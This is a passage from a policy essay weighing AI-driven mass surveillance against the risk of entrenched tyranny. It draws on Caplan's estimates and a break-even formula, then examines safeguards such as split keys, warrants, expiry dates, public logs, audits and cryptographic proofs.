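Whoever wins the case, a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A refusal can therefore delay a use or draw attention to it, but a government can prevent even that by choosing a more willing supplier. It is also fair to object on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Congress could answer that objection by passing a law that limits the combining of purchased records, which would bind every supplier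 and agency.

### Whether a tyranny could become permanent

The worst outcome would be a government that used the system to make itself impossible to remove. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why past totalitarian states ended and whether new technology could keep future ones from ending. He thought that, apart from those that lost wars, such as Nazi Germany, most ended because their own leaders loosened control. Stalin's and Mao's successors believed less fervently in the cause and compared their countries with richer ones abroad.

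Caplan thought that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but probably wouldn't, by itself, make totalitarian states last longer. Stalin's successors kept the population in line by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without putting cameras in every home. A permanent tyranny would have to solve the problem of succession. Caplan considered whether one could last with the help of life extension for the ruler, genetic screening for loyalty, or a world government, which would leave no richer countries to envy or foreign armies to fear.

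Under his argument, surveillance is still important if the ruler turns it on the elite. It could detect doubts among generals, ministers and possible heirs, the kind of people who ended earlier regimes. AI could also replace many of the officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. Nobody has tested either idea, and a ruler's heirs might still change their minds once they controlled the system.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one government remained. These are guesses, as he said, but the gap between the last two matters for Bostrom's proposal, because worldwide surveillance might require the strong global governance that Caplan feared most.

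### A break-even rule

A decision-maker can compare the two dangers with a simple rule. Build the system if:

p × r × C > q × T

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that the system removes, and C is the harm the catastrophe would do. The system also adds a chance q of lasting tyranny, which would do harm T. The rule generalises the earlier rough calculation, which treated the two outcomes as equally bad.

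Take p as 2 per cent, r as 50 per cent and q as 1 per cent. The system then removes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and adds a 1 per cent chance of tyranny, so it is worth building only if the catastrophe would be worse than the tyranny. Changing q alone gives:

| Added chance of lasting tyranny (q) | Build only if the tyranny would be |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 per cent | Less than 10 times as bad as the catastrophe |
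| 0.5 per cent | Less than twice as bad |
| 1 per cent | Less bad than the catastrophe |
| 2 per cent | Less than half as bad |
| 5 per cent | Less than a fifth as bad |

Nobody can estimate q well enough to tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, yet that difference changes the answer for anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is between one and ten times as bad as the catastrophe. People also disagree about how bad the catastrophe (C) would be compared with the tyranny (T). A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold would kill over a billion people, but the survivors might recover within decades, whereas a permanent tyranny would harm every later generation. Someone who cares a lot about future people could reasonably think the tyranny worse, unless the catastrophe would cause extinction.

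The value of r is also optimistic, because on Bostrom's assumptions a system must stop about 99 per cent of attempts to cut the risk by half. If it stopped only half of them, r would be about 8 per cent, and the highest acceptable q for equally bad outcomes would fall from 1 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

On Caplan's figures, a system that led to a single world government would add 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. It would then be worth building only if that tyranny were less than a twenty-fifth as bad as the catastrophe. This comparison is a little unfair, because his figures cover a thousand years and p might be much higher over so long a period. If p were 50 per cent, the benefit and the added risk would again balance if the two outcomes were equally bad.

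The rule leaves out the system's price and chilling effects, which belong on the right-hand side whether or not a tyranny follows. It also treats r and q as independent, although many safeguards that lower q also lower r by slowing the system down or stopping it from acting.

### Safeguards and how each can fail

#### Consent of several bodies

Designers can split the system's key among several bodies, such as a court, a legislature and an ombudsman, so that none can run it alone. Suppose there are five bodies, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. The tyrant's chance of controlling the system is one in 100,000 if all five have to agree, and about 0.9 per cent if any three are enough.

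Requiring all five bodies is much safer against tyranny but worse in an emergency. If each is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, at least one will be unreachable 23 per cent of the time. If any three were enough, the system would be unavailable only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on the bodies being independent. If one party wins an election and appoints the heads of all five, the tyrant needs only that one victory. The bodies have to approve software changes as well as searches, or whoever writes the updates could bypass them.

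#### Warrants

To get a warrant, an official must give a judge specific grounds for a search. But a judge who sits in secret and hears only the government's side can approve far too much. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorised the bulk collection of American telephone records, on the theory that practically all of them were relevant to terrorism investigations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later concluded that the statute didn't allow this. Warrants also offer no protection where the law doesn't require them, as with the purchased records that Amodei described.

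#### Expiry dates

A monitoring power with an expiry date ends unless the legislature renews it. The expiry date on the law behind the telephone programme forced Congress to vote in 2015, and bulk collection ended that year. The European law on voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026 because it also had an expiry date. But Congress had renewed the American law several times before 2015, and a legislature is unlikely to let such a power expire soon after an attack.

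When a surveillance law expires, usually only the legal permission ends, and the cameras stay in place for the next government. A stronger rule would require the bodies holding the decryption keys to delete them unless the legislature voted to renew the law. Without the keys, nobody could read the old recordings, and a new government would have to set up the system again in public view.

#### Public logs

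An operator can log every search and publish the log in a form that outsiders can check for tampering. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later code, and anyone with an earlier copy would notice. The operator can withhold names and delay publication to avoid warning suspects.

A log records only what passes through the system, and it is accurate only if people fill it in honestly. Reporters found out about the Texas search because the officer had typed in the log, as his reason, that the woman had an abortion. If he had typed "investigation", the entry would have looked like thousands of others.

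#### Independent audit

Auditors can read records that are closed to the public. The Oversight Board's study of the telephone records, for example, depended on access to classified files. However, auditors may learn more than the people they supervise, which is the recursive oversight problem. A government can also remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the Board's members, leaving it without the quorum it needed to begin new work. An auditor whose budget and appointment depend on the agency under review therefore gives little protection against the government that controls both.

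#### Proof that the approved procedure was followed

Cryptography can reduce how much an auditor has to see. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed a way for an agency to prove that it had applied the same approved rules to everybody without publishing the rules or the data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For a monitoring system it would work like this:

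1. Before the system starts, the agency publishes a commitment to the approved program. This is a code that works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the program but prevents the agency from swapping it later.
2. For each decision, the agency publishes similar commitments to the data it used and to the result.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives the committed result.
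4. Anybody can check the proof. If a court needs to know more, it can order the agency to open the envelopes.

Requiring proof that the approved program was run would expose an official who secretly changed it for one person. But the proof would still be valid if the approved program flagged everyone who attended a demonstration, or if someone fed it false data. An official could also copy a name from the screen and look it up in another database. And proving each step of a large AI model's calculation takes far more computing power than running the model, so for now a designer would probably have to rely on sealed hardware, which has its own weaknesses.

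### What an auditor would look for

Random checks of searches would find common abuses but miss rare ones. If one search in 1,000 is improper, an auditor has to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and then has to recognise it as improper. Looking for patterns is more efficient. The Kansas chief's 228 searches for two people's cars would have stood out in a simple list of repeatedly searched plates, especially if it left out plates linked to an open case.

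An auditor of a system with a narrow protective mandate should check:

- whether every unlocked recording has an approval and a case file, and whether the hardware's own count of unlockings matches the log
- which users search for the same person repeatedly, or for colleagues, relatives, journalists, judges or politicians
- whether the software and its list of targets still match the approved versions, and who agreed to each change
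- what share of searches concerned the harm in the mandate, and how that share has moved since the system began
- how many reasons are too vague to check
- how often the bodies that hold the keys have said no
- where data leaves the system, including copies that went to other agencies and records that the operator bought from outside

Very few refusals could mean that officials request only proper searches, or that nobody reads the requests. The auditor can find out which by submitting a few fake requests that break the rules, such as one for the movements of an invented opposition candidate, much as undercover investigators carried fake bombs through airport checkpoints. The test costs little and exposes nobody's private life.

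Some changes of purpose will be lawful, as Singapore's became in 2021. The auditor can't forbid these, but can publish the original mandate beside the current one each year, so that legislators see the total change as well as the latest small one.

The auditor should also test whether the operator can still shut the system down. Once a year, engineers could switch it off in one district for a week and delete that district's stored data and keys. If they report that traffic control, ambulance dispatch or welfare payments now depend on it, the system has become hard to dismantle, and the legislature should hear about this while those services can still be separated from the system.
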